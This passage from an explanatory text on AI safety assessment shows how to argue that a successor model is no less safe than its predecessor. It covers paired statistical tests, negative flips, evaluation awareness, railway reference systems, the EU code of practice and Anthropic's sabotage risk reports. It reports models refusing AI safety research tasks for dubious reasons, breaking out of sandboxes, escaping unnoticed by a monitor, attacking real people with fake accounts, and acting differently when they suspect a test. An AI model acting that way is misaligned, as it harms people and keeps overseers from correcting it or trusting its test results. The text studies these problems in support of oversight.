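Letting testers' impressions block a release may be the most useful of these for an assessor. A person who talks to a model for an hour can notice something nobody has thought to measure. But impressions are vague, and a company under pressure to release can always find a reason to discount them.

### A test plan for B

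B's developer should test the final 8-bit version, with the new inference code and the same system prompt that customers will get. A sensible order would be:

1. Test the inference code as ordinary software: send A's stored answers through it to the filter, and check its network access. For C4, add only the short test of B's skill at finding software flaws.
2. Run the priority requests: harmful ones in the style of support messages, and those that A has failed before. Stop and repair B if it does badly.
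3. Run the complete set of harmful requests for C2 on both A and B under the same conditions. Add some requests that neither model could have seen, in case B recognises the old ones as tests.
4. Collect B's harmful answers and send them through the filter for C3.
5. Repeat the tests for C1, making a serious effort to get past B's refusals.
6. Write new tests based on the support dialogues and on anything the comparison of the two networks turned up. These should cover false promises of refunds and agreeing with customers who are wrong, including in long conversations.
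7. Have experienced testers talk to B freely, and let them block the release without a failed test to point to.
8. Release B to a small share of customers, with A ready to take over again. Count how often B promises something the company doesn't owe, because customers may give those answers the highest ratings.

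## Showing that the new version is no worse than the old

B's test plan includes sending the full set of harmful requests for C2 to both models. If the set has 10,000 requests, and A gives a harmful answer to 20 of them and B to 26, the result shows neither that B is worse than A nor that it is no worse.

### Comparing the models request by request

Both models answered the same requests, so the developer can sort the results into pairs:

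| | B refuses | B complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 9,962 | 18 | 9,980 |
| A complies | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 9,974 | 26 | 10,000 |

The models behaved alike on all but 30 requests, so only those 30 bear on which model is worse. If A and B were equally likely to comply, which of them complied on each of the 30 would be like the result of a coin toss. The chance that B would be the one that complied on 18 or more is about 0.18. Doubling this, to include the chance that A would be the one that complied on 18 or more, gives a p-value of about 0.36. This is the exact version of McNemar's test.

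The developer should also estimate how large the difference could be. If only A fails *a* requests and only B fails *b*, out of *n*, then the worsening and its standard error are

*d* = (*b* − *a*) / *n*,  SE = √(*a* + *b* − (*b* − *a*)²/*n*) / *n*.

Here *d* is 0.06 percentage points and SE is about 0.055. The 95% interval is *d* ± 1.96 × SE, or about −0.05 to +0.17 percentage points. If the developer had sent each model its own set of 10,000 requests and got the same totals, the interval would have been wider, from −0.07 to +0.19. Pairing narrows the interval more when the models tend to fail on the same requests.

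The same judge also has to grade both models, and it has to be very accurate. A judge that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers would add about ten false failures to each model's count, which is half of A's total. The two models gave only 46 harmful answers between them, so people can read them all. Checking for harmful answers that the judge missed is more work, because they could be anywhere in the other 19,954.

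### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Because the p-value is 0.36, the developer could truthfully report that B showed no statistically significant degradation, which is the condition in Lee and colleagues' template for updates. But the interval includes both the possibility that B is slightly better than A and the possibility that it complies nearly twice as often.

In a small test, this condition may be impossible to fail. If the models disagree on five requests or fewer, the two-sided test cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, because even when all five disagreements go the same way, the p-value is 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625. If the developer had sent only 1,000 requests, and A had complied with none and B with five, B's observed rate would be 0.5%, well over the limit in C2, but the difference would not be significant.

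A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that B is worse than A by at least the margin. B passes only if the upper end of the interval is below the margin. With a margin of 0.1 percentage points, B fails because the upper end is 0.17. B may be as safe as A, but the developer has not shown it, and a smaller test would have made the interval wider.

The assessor can choose the margin by working back from the extra harm it would allow. A margin of 0.1 percentage points would allow 100 more harmful answers per 100,000 harmful requests. If the filter still misses 5% of them, five more would reach a user. That is a third of the 15 that A's safety case allows in total, so a cautious assessor might want a smaller margin.

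Small margins need large tests. For an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *r* / (*m* − *d*)²

requests, where *r* is the share on which the models disagree, *m* is the margin and *d* is now the true worsening. With *r* = 0.3% and *m* = 0.1 percentage points, a B that is exactly as good as A needs about 23,500 requests. A B that is truly 0.06 points worse is still inside the margin, but needs about 147,000.

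In a very large test, B can be significantly worse and still pass. With a million requests and a measured worsening of 0.03 points, the interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.04. The assessor would then know that B is worse and would be accepting the loss deliberately. (Doing this for one successor after another can add up to a large decline.)

### B also misses the absolute limit

C2 requires 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. The one-sided upper bound is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing so few failures. It is about 0.29% for A, which had 20 failures, and 0.36% for B, which had 26. Only A therefore meets C2, even though B's observed rate of 0.26% is below the limit.

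A passed with 20 failures, the most the test allows. Even a good model, with a true failure rate of 0.2%, would fail this test about 44% of the time. With 30,000 requests, the limit would be 74 failures, and the same model would pass about 97% of the time.

Retesting B on fresh sets of 10,000 makes it more likely to pass by chance. A model with a true rate of exactly 0.3% has about a 3.5% chance of passing a single test, but about a 30% chance of passing at least once in ten. The developer should therefore fix the size of the test in advance and report every attempt in the safety case.

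### Gains and losses that cancel out

The 18 requests that A refused and B answered are negative flips, and the 12 that went the other way are positive flips. The change in the failure count is the difference between them, so it doesn't reveal how many there were. (CAPA deals with the same problem in multiple-choice tests.)

In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon studied the problem in image classifiers and argued that making a new version consistent with the old one can matter as much in practice as reducing its overall error. They trained new models to imitate the old one, giving more weight to examples the old model had classified correctly, so that the new model would be less likely to copy its mistakes. Using several networks together as the old model reduced negative flips further without lowering accuracy. B's developer could apply the idea by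 adding A's refusals to the fine-tuning data. Work on such methods continues, for example in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

B's conversion to 8 bits can cause flips too. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models with compressed versions of themselves in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. Even where accuracy was similar, some answers had changed from right to wrong and a similar proportion from wrong to right. The compressed models were also significantly worse at MT-Bench, a test in which models write free-form answers. Those models are old now, but unchanged benchmark scores are still not enough reason to approve a compressed model.

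Newer research tries to predict how many decisions compression will change. One measure is total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Suppose the original model gives one token a probability of 0.55 and another 0.45, and the compressed model gives them 0.48 and 0.52. The total variation is 0.07, and the most likely token changes. If the first token's probability had instead fallen from 0.95 to 0.88, the total variation would also be 0.07, but the most likely token would stay the same.

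Total variation puts an upper limit on the flip rate, but *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found, over 802 compressed and perturbed configurations, that the limit allows several times more flips than compression causes. The ratio it found between divergence and flips held in two tests planned in advance, except on code for two new models. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites a finding by Almeida Felicio that the flip rate was close to the average total variation for 19 language models. If this holds for B, the developer can estimate from ordinary text how many tokens the conversion changed, without anyone marking answers. That is a useful first check, but most changed tokens are harmless ("sure" instead of "certainly"), and the estimate doesn't show how many turn a refusal into an answer.

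Some flips happen even when nobody has changed the model. *Sirius-Tiamat* describes work in which Blagojevich and Sunderland count only the flips beyond those caused by changing the software that runs the model, restarting it or grouping requests differently. B's developer can get a similar baseline by running A twice. If A's second run produces 11 negative and 11 positive flips against its first, B's 18 negative flips are much less alarming. Random flips tend to cancel out in the average but widen the interval, which the developer can narrow by sending each request to both models several times.

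The developer should also check which kinds of request the flips occur on. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 requests are in the style of customer complaints, and that A alone fails one of these and B alone fails 11. The paired test gives p ≈ 0.006 for this group, while B does slightly better than A on all the other requests. That would be good evidence that the support dialogues taught B to give in to complaining customers, but only if the developer chose this group before seeing the results. A developer who searches 50 groups could find a p-value that low by chance up to about a quarter of the time.

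The paired set for C2 should include jailbroken versions of the requests, because B might refuse a plain request, as A does, but comply with a jailbroken version that A would refuse. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) distinguishes these robustness negative flips, where the new model has lost the old one's resistance to manipulated inputs, from ordinary negative flips.

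### Rare failures

Some failures are so serious that the developer hopes to see none. If a model fails none of *n* independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Under this "rule of three", C2 requires a thousand requests without a failure, and a limit of one in a million requires three million. The bound rises to about 4.7/*n* with one failure and 6.3/*n* with two.

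Two failure-free test records are weak evidence that the new version is no worse than the old. If neither version fails in 10,000 tests, the new version's failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 while the old version's is one in a million.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest level, yet acknowledges how hard it is to show extremely high reliability that way. The article cites a classic paper on the subject, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

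The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful for sets of prompts. Suppose the testers wrote 10,000 requests by taking 500 topics and wording each in 20 ways. If a model that fails on one wording always fails on the other 19, they have only 500 independent tests, and the bound is 0.6% instead of 0.03%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation and derives cautious bounds for systems that have shown no failures.

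### What A's record in use is worth

By the time B is ready, A may have answered millions of real requests. ISO 26262 lets carmakers use such a history in a proven-in-use argument, where they rely on an item's record in the field instead of repeating some of the development work. The item's definition and conditions of use must be identical or very nearly so.

For the strictest grade, D, the rate of relevant incidents has to be below one per billion hours, with 70% confidence. At that confidence level, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 1.2, so the manufacturer needs about 1.2 billion hours without an incident, compared with 3 billion at 95% confidence. A million cars driven for 400 hours a year would accumulate 1.2 billion hours in three years.

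B could not use A's record under this rule, because fine-tuning and rounding changed nearly all the weights. Even for A, a proven-in-use argument would be weak evidence for C2, because it relies on people reporting incidents. A driver whose brakes fail is likely to complain, but somebody who asked for a harmful answer and got it has little reason to. A's record is better evidence for C4, since network logs would show many kinds of escape even if nobody complained.

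A developer might argue instead that B is an improved A, so A's record should count in B's favour. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) treats proven-in-use arguments together with related ones, such as the claim that a new system is "globally at least equivalent" to an old one.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that an assessor can be too optimistic about a new system even when certain that it is better than the old one. This can happen when the assessor applies beliefs about the old system unchanged to the new one, then updates them with the new system's test results. The method seems cautious because it gives the new system no initial credit for being better.

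Suppose the assessor thinks A's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 or 100 in 10,000. B is certainly no worse. If A is good, B is the same, and if A is bad, B fails only 20 times in 10,000. B then passes 500 tests without a failure. The assessor updates by multiplying the weight of each possible rate *p* by the chance of that result, (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰:

| Assumption about B | Possible failures per 10,000 | Average before testing | Average after 500 clean tests |
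|---|---|---|---|
| B is just like A | 1 or 100 | 50.5 | 1.7 |
| B is better if A is bad | 1 or 20 | 10.5 | 6.3 |

Before the tests, treating B as if it were A was the cautious choice. After B passes them all, doing so understates B's expected failure rate by a factor of almost four, because the improvement removed the kind of bad system that the tests were good at detecting. A system that fails 100 times in 10,000 has only a 0.7% chance of passing all 500 tests, so a clean result nearly rules it out. A system that fails 20 times in 10,000 has a 37% chance, so it remains quite plausible after the same result.

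Littlewood and colleagues therefore propose a conservative method that combines the old system's record with the assessor's confidence that the new one is an improvement. A simple calculation in the same spirit adds up the assessor's doubts. If the assessor is 95% confident that the old system's failure rate is below some limit and 90% confident that the new system is no worse, the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so they can be at least 85% confident that the new system's rate is below the limit too.

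The 90% is hard to justify for B. Engineers who fix a known bug have a specific reason to expect an improvement. B's developer was trying to improve customer support, not strengthen the refusals, and the Alpaca experiments suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them.

### When the models recognise the test

All these comparisons depend on the models behaving in tests as they do in use. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, so the comparison becomes misleading if the successor detects tests more often than its predecessor.

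Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. On these figures, Mythos 5.2 looks about as good as Opus 5.5 and far better than Mythos 5. But it also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

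The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

To see how this biases a comparison, let *s* be the share of test requests on which a model suspects a test. Let *u* be its failure rate when it suspects one and *v* its rate when it doesn't. The test measures

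*su* + (1 − *s*)*v*,

while the rate in ordinary use should be close to *v*. Suppose neither A nor B ever fails when it suspects a test. A suspects one 20% of the time and otherwise fails on 0.25% of harmful requests, so it scores 0.20%. B suspects one 60% of the time and otherwise fails on 0.5%, so it also scores 0.20%. The test finds no difference, although B will fail twice as often in use. More requests would not help, because they would only make the wrong answer more precise.

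The comparison is less distorted if both models are equally likely to suspect a test. If both did so 60% of the time, A's measured failure rate would be 0.10% and B's 0.20%, so the test would correctly show that B fails twice as often. But the measured increase would be 0.10 percentage points when the real one is 0.25, which matters if the assessor has set a margin in percentage points.

It is unclear how much evaluation awareness affects the Claude models' behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's automated audits, in which an investigator examined the models' internals. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the resulting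 change in behaviour. The objection is fair, because a score can't be corrected using only the share of aware transcripts.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing estimate could change the conclusions. If the audit shares also apply to the sandbox test and an aware model never misbehaves, the rates for unaware models are 3.1/0.57 ≈ 5.4% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3/0.64 ≈ 5.2% for Opus 5.5, which reverses their order. Mythos 5.2 would still be an improvement on Mythos 5. If it were no better than Mythos 5 when unaware, 43% awareness would only reduce its rate from 39% to about 22%, still far above the observed 3.1%. But if awareness affected its behaviour in 92% or more of the scenarios, it could account for the entire drop. AISI's figure of 96% is above that threshold, although a model can consider that something might be a test without acting differently because of it.

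In July 2026, during an AISI security evaluation, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

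Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July evaluation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. B's developer should therefore not discount any of the 26 failures on the grounds that B wrote that the request was probably a test.

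A comparison can also look reassuring because it measures what a model is willing to do but not what it is able to do. In another AISI experiment, researchers had models try to get out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. These figures exclude refusals, which made up 64% of the model's runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version tested had its safeguards switched off. A new model can therefore be no more likely than its predecessor to leave a sandbox by choice, yet much better at getting out when told to. For C4, an assessor needs to compare both willingness and ability.

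To check whether one model recognizes tests more often than the other, B's developer can give both models the same 10,000 requests and count how often each model's output mentions a possible test. The developer can also examine the models' internals for signs of recognition that don't appear in the output. B was trained on 20,000 realistic support dialogues, so it might be more likely than A to treat a bare harmful request, with no customer behind it, as a test. Using requests from real traffic would reduce the problem for both models.

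The developer can also run the set again with a note telling both models that it is a test. If B's failure rate then falls sharply and A's barely changes, the original comparison probably made B look better than it is. The developer could also keep only the requests that neither model suspected, but this may leave too few. If A suspects 20% of the 10,000 requests and B 60%, only 2,000 to 4,000 are left, far fewer than the 23,500 needed for a margin of 0.1 percentage points.

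## How developers of frontier models argue from a predecessor

Comparing failure counts addresses one claim at a time, and for B it did not settle even C2. Frontier model developers usually have a full safety analysis of an earlier model and want to reuse as much of it as possible for the new one. European railways have allowed a similar shortcut for years, and the EU's code of practice for AI and Anthropic's risk reports contain newer versions of it.

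### Reference systems on the railways

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* applies to technical, operational and organisational changes to a railway. The company proposing a change first decides whether it is significant. It considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, whether the company could monitor and reverse it, and which smaller changes came before it. If the change is significant, the company has to identify the hazards and show that the risks are acceptable. It can show this by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one, or by estimating the risk explicitly. The independent assessor must not dictate which of these methods the company uses.

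For the comparison, the company needs a reference system that meets these conditions:

- It has proved acceptably safe in use, and would still qualify for approval in the country where the change will happen.
- It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
- It operates under similar operational conditions.
- It operates under similar environmental conditions.

The risks from any hazard that the reference system covers then count as acceptable. The company can take its safety requirements from the reference system's safety analyses or records. It can also limit its search for hazards to confirming that the reference is relevant and listing how the new system differs from it.

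Suppose a railway wants to install door controls already used on similar trains, but in a version that closes the doors a second faster. The comparison covers the hazard of doors opening between stations, but not the faster closing, which could trap more passengers. The railway has to show that the faster doors are at least as safe as the old ones, using another reference system or one of the other two methods. If it can't, it has to add safety measures.

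Requiring that the reference still qualify for approval excludes old systems whose good records were due to luck or that met weaker rules. Requiring similar operating conditions would have excluded Ariane 4 as a reference for Ariane 5's guidance unit, despite Ariane 4's good record, because the two rockets' trajectories were so different.

An assessment body has to check both how the company applied the method and what it found. The body may be part of the same company if it is independent and competent.

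### "Similarly safe or safer" AI models

The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

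That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies to the most advanced models, those with systemic risk. Developers must always assess four such risks: loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Appendix 2 lets a developer rely on an earlier model for one of these risks without doing so for the others.

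An earlier model can serve as a "safe reference model" for a risk if:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or the developer has completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and given its report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.
2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models.
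3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risks are unacceptable.

A new model can then count as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if:

1. The developer has looked for risks and does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
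3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that it could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

High scores on these benchmarks count against the new model, presumably because the benchmarks measure abilities that somebody could misuse. In a test like the one for C2, by contrast, the developer hopes that B will do at least as well as A.

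The allowance for error strongly affects how often a new model passes. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks on two equally capable models, and the results are independent. The new model has an even chance of scoring higher on each benchmark, so the chance that it scores higher on none of them is about 1 in 1,000. If the developer ignores increases of up to two standard errors, the new model passes about 79% of the time. A model that is really better by one standard error on every benchmark still passes about 18% of the time.

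A developer could exploit this by testing less, as with any check for a significant difference. To prevent this, Samwald and colleagues require a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors and missing information. That should make noisy results count against the developer, as in a non-inferiority test, but the code gives no figures for the margin.

The condition about known differences has a similar weakness, because a developer that never tests whether a new model refuses fewer harmful requests will not know if it does. The words "reasonably foresee" make ignorance a weaker excuse, since published experiments have shown that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

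### What the developer no longer has to do

A model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer frees its developer from several duties:

- Independent outside evaluators don't have to test the model for that risk before release.
- After release, the developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access for research on that risk, including access to the model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards.
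- The developer doesn't have to update its report to the AI Office every six months, which it otherwise must for its most capable models. This exemption applies only if the model qualifies for every systemic risk the developer has identified.
- The developer doesn't have to publish a summary of the report.

The developer still has to identify the risks, decide whether they are acceptable and report to the AI Office. The report must also explain how both models meet the conditions in Appendix 2.

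If the earlier model stops qualifying as a safe reference, perhaps because someone discovers a dangerous ability in it, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped. If the developer finds that the newer model's own risks are unacceptable, another part of the code requires it to act, and to withdraw the model where necessary. But Appendix 2 doesn't itself require withdrawal during those six months, which is a long time to leave a model in use after the main argument for its safety has failed.

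The railway rules and the code differ most in what they require of the reference and in who checks the comparison:

| | Railways | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Why the reference counts as safe | It has proved safe in use and would still qualify for approval | It passed the full assessment, or was on the market before 10 July 2025 |
| What has to be similar | Functions, interfaces, and operational and environmental conditions | Ways of causing harm, benchmark scores and known characteristics |
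| What happens if there is a difference | The company shows at least the same level of safety, or adds safety measures | The model qualifies only if the developer foresees no material increase in risk |
| Who checks | An independent assessment body | The AI Office receives a written justification, but the duty to use outside evaluators no longer applies |

Models from before the code can therefore serve as references even though nobody has put them through the full assessment. Claude Opus 4, for example, was already on the market in July 2025. The missing assessment leaves a gap, because the argument from A to B assumes that somebody has found A acceptable. The gap is understandable, since no model could have completed an assessment that did not exist yet. It probably matters less each year, because a new model has to score no higher than its reference, and few new flagship models will score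 as low as a model from early 2025.

### The case for the clause

Campos, the founder of the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, gave a practical argument for the clause in an August 2025 talk, *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025). Campos imagines a company that trains versions of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and plans to release all three. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the other two, most of its effort should go into Opus. Testing all three equally would take experts away from the model most likely to be dangerous.

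The number of models is another reason. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations fall under the systemic-risk rules by default. The people who led the drafting assumed that the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass this threshold within a few years. If all of them needed outside evaluators, the few qualified teams would spend much of their time on models well behind the most capable ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, included a section on similarly safe or safer models in a sample safety framework that companies can adapt (METR, 2025).

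In Campos's example, the reference model is more capable than the models that rely on it. The clause suits smaller models in the same family, compressed versions and minor updates. It is much less useful for the usual successor, which a company releases because it can do more than the last model. Such a successor will normally score higher on the benchmarks, so its developer would have to argue that the increase is minor.

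### Which models Anthropic's first sabotage report covered

Anthropic has tried to extend a safety analysis to later models that may be somewhat more capable. In its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report mainly about Opus 4, but also listed 13 claims that the conclusion depends on, each with examples of what would call it into question. A later model is covered if all the claims still hold. These are some of them:

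| Claim | What would call it into question |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited the model's alignment | Anthropic deploys a newly fine-tuned model widely without an audit |
| The audit method still works on the model | Its reasoning improves by at least as much as frontier models did in three months of early 2025, or far more of its reasoning happens outside readable text |
| People can see what the model does | In a setting where sabotage is possible, fewer than 25 technical staff have a meaningful view of its behaviour |
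| People take part in critical safety and security research | The model does nearly all the work in one area, and no expert routinely reviews it closely enough to spot serious problems |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude for important decisions | Credible reports say that a government using Claude relies on an AI model in this way |
| Progress is gradual | Training uses at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes as for the last covered model in significant use, or pretraining brings gains equivalent to five times the computing power |

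Reinforcement learning episodes are practice attempts for which the model receives a score. The limit applies to the increase over the last covered model, so it doesn't prevent a long chain of references in which each increase is less than five times.

Anthropic wrote that small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly affect alignment, so it expected nearly every new model to need an audit. It made an exception for a very small "patch" that used less than 5% of the computing power of the earlier model's fine-tuning and was not expected to change the model's alignment. For other models, repeating part of the audit could be enough if the findings were similar to those for Opus 4 or less worrying.

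Opus 4.1 met these conditions. Anthropic expected it to behave largely like Opus 4 because of how it had built the model. It ran a shorter alignment audit before release and found no major new reasons for concern. Anthropic then went through the 13 claims one by one. For six of them, its only explanation was that the release of Opus 4.1 did not change the claim. Five of these six concerned the model's surroundings, such as Anthropic's security measures and how governments use Claude.

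Separating the claims is sensible, and it resembles keeping C4 while reopening C2. But two of the six claims are that Anthropic's security makes it hard to insert hidden weaknesses into its software or to steal a model's weights, and whether this is hard depends on who is trying. Leaving these claims alone was reasonable for Opus 4.1, a moderate improvement on Opus 4, but it would be wrong for a model that was much better at finding software flaws.

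Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not meet the conditions. Anthropic cited both models' increased awareness of being evaluated, which the report did not address well, and Sonnet's additional capabilities. It thought the report would need at least minor revisions to cover the two models.

Haiku's exclusion is the more instructive of the two because Haiku is the smallest kind of Claude model, the sort that Campos expected to benefit from the EU clause. The report left it out because tests of its behaviour had become harder to trust, although Anthropic did not cite its capabilities as a problem. Low benchmark scores would not reveal this under the EU code either, so the developer would have to recognise the greater awareness as a difference that could increase the risk.

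### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 used the predecessor as evidence about the new model's goals. The argument has these steps:

1. People had used Opus 4.5 and earlier models very widely, including for fairly high-stakes work.
2. If any of these models had consistently pursued a dangerous goal, somebody would probably have seen warning signs.
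3. Nobody had, so Anthropic's way of training models tends to produce ones without such goals.
4. Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 in its training and abilities that it was very unlikely to have such a goal.

Anthropic used this alongside an alignment audit that found no dangerous goals and an argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the audit. Anthropic considered none of the three sufficient alone.

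It also explained where the argument from similarity could fail. The argument can't show that all future models will be safe, because it needs a predecessor that had similar training, was not dramatically less capable and showed no significant warning signs under close study. Somebody could also poison the training data and change a model's goals without changing its abilities. A model might hide its goals so carefully that even months of public use would not reveal them. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for current models, because it would expect less careful models to have shown warning signs first.

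The number of earlier models provides little support without the claim that the models are similar. If ten independent models from the same process all turned out to have no dangerous goals, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one has them would still be about 26%, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Successive Claude models are not independent, and nobody can be certain that the earlier ones had no hidden goals, so counting them provides even weaker evidence. Most of the argument's strength has to come from knowing how the models are trained and why the changes should not matter.

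METR objected that the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were too large for this argument, and that a claim of similarity needs experimental support. This seems right. Anthropic said that the models differed "to a moderate degree in several ways" and withheld some details to protect its intellectual property, so readers of the public version can't judge whether the differences were small enough. A list of differences in training also doesn't show how they affect a model's goals, just as a list of changed weights doesn't show which of A's claims are affected.

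Anthropic had some indirect experimental evidence. Its researchers tried to train misaligned models on purpose and found that small changes to the normal training did not readily produce a consistent or well-hidden dangerous goal. One of their models misbehaved in some settings but not in others. In another study, they needed heavy-handed training to instil a hidden objective, and then further intensive training to stop the model from readily disclosing it. These experiments mostly used models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, which were less capable than Opus 4.6. They also concern consistent goals, but narrow fine-tuning can make a model misbehave broadly without a consistent goal.

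A more direct experiment would be to train several smaller models with and without each major change made for Opus 4.6. Researchers could run the same audit on all of them and check whether models with and without a change differed more than two runs of the old training did. They could also use the predecessor to predict the successor's behaviour, and write the predictions down before testing it. If the predictions were accurate for many behaviours, researchers would have some reason to trust predictions about behaviours they can't test.

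Anthropic also used Opus 4.5 and earlier Claude models to run or score parts of the audit of Opus 4.6. It trusted them mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing their work, and partly because Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected in real use. A hidden fault in Opus 4.5 could therefore undermine both the argument from similarity and some of the test results meant to check that argument.

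Outside testing provides some protection against this. Before Opus 4.5 was released, AISI found that the model sometimes refused to take part in certain AI safety research tasks for dubious reasons, a problem Anthropic had not identified. Anthropic considered these refusals rare in ordinary use and easy to get around. Outside testing is one of the duties that the EU clause removes.

In April 2026, Anthropic's risk update for Claude Mythos Preview gave this "continuity argument" less weight because the jump in capability was larger. This adjustment was right, but it means the argument helps least with the models that most need a strong safety case. Behaviour can also change a lot between versions within one family. Mythos 5.2 did far better than Mythos 5 on the sandbox test described earlier, and a change that large could presumably also be for the worse.

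### When a model is "significantly more capable"

The coverage conditions help Anthropic decide whether an existing analysis applies to a new model, while a separate rule determines when it must publish a new risk report. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires a report every three to six months instead of one for each release. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, and Anthropic can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

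Between these reports, Anthropic has to publish an analysis of an individual model in two situations:

- **A public release.** Anthropic releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development.
- **Internal use.** Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

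Even a model that triggers the rule doesn't necessarily get an assessment from scratch, because the analysis can focus on how the new model's abilities and tendencies change the earlier conclusions.

The policy gives no number or test for "significantly", and Anthropic makes the decision itself. A nuclear operator also makes the first judgement about its own changes, but its regulator can review the written answers. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's governing trust can also request a review, and the company says it is working towards making outside review regular.

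A public release triggers a separate analysis only if the model is significantly more capable than the models before it. The pilot report did not cover Haiku 4.5, because that model was more aware of being tested, but such a change would not trigger a separate analysis on its own. Nor would a model becoming much less willing to refuse. The next regular report would cover a model with either change, but it could be up to six months away. The rule for internal models is better in this respect because it compares risks, which depend on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

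Capability is still a reasonable first check, because it is easier to measure than alignment and a large increase can invalidate many parts of an old analysis at once, including the security measures and the audit. It would be safer to also check for large changes in behaviour, such as a rise in compliance with harmful requests or in suspicion of being tested.

### Is B similarly safe?

Suppose that A has passed the EU code's full assessment and that the dangerous task in C1 is making a chemical weapon. The developer wants to treat A as a safe reference model and B as similarly safe for this risk.

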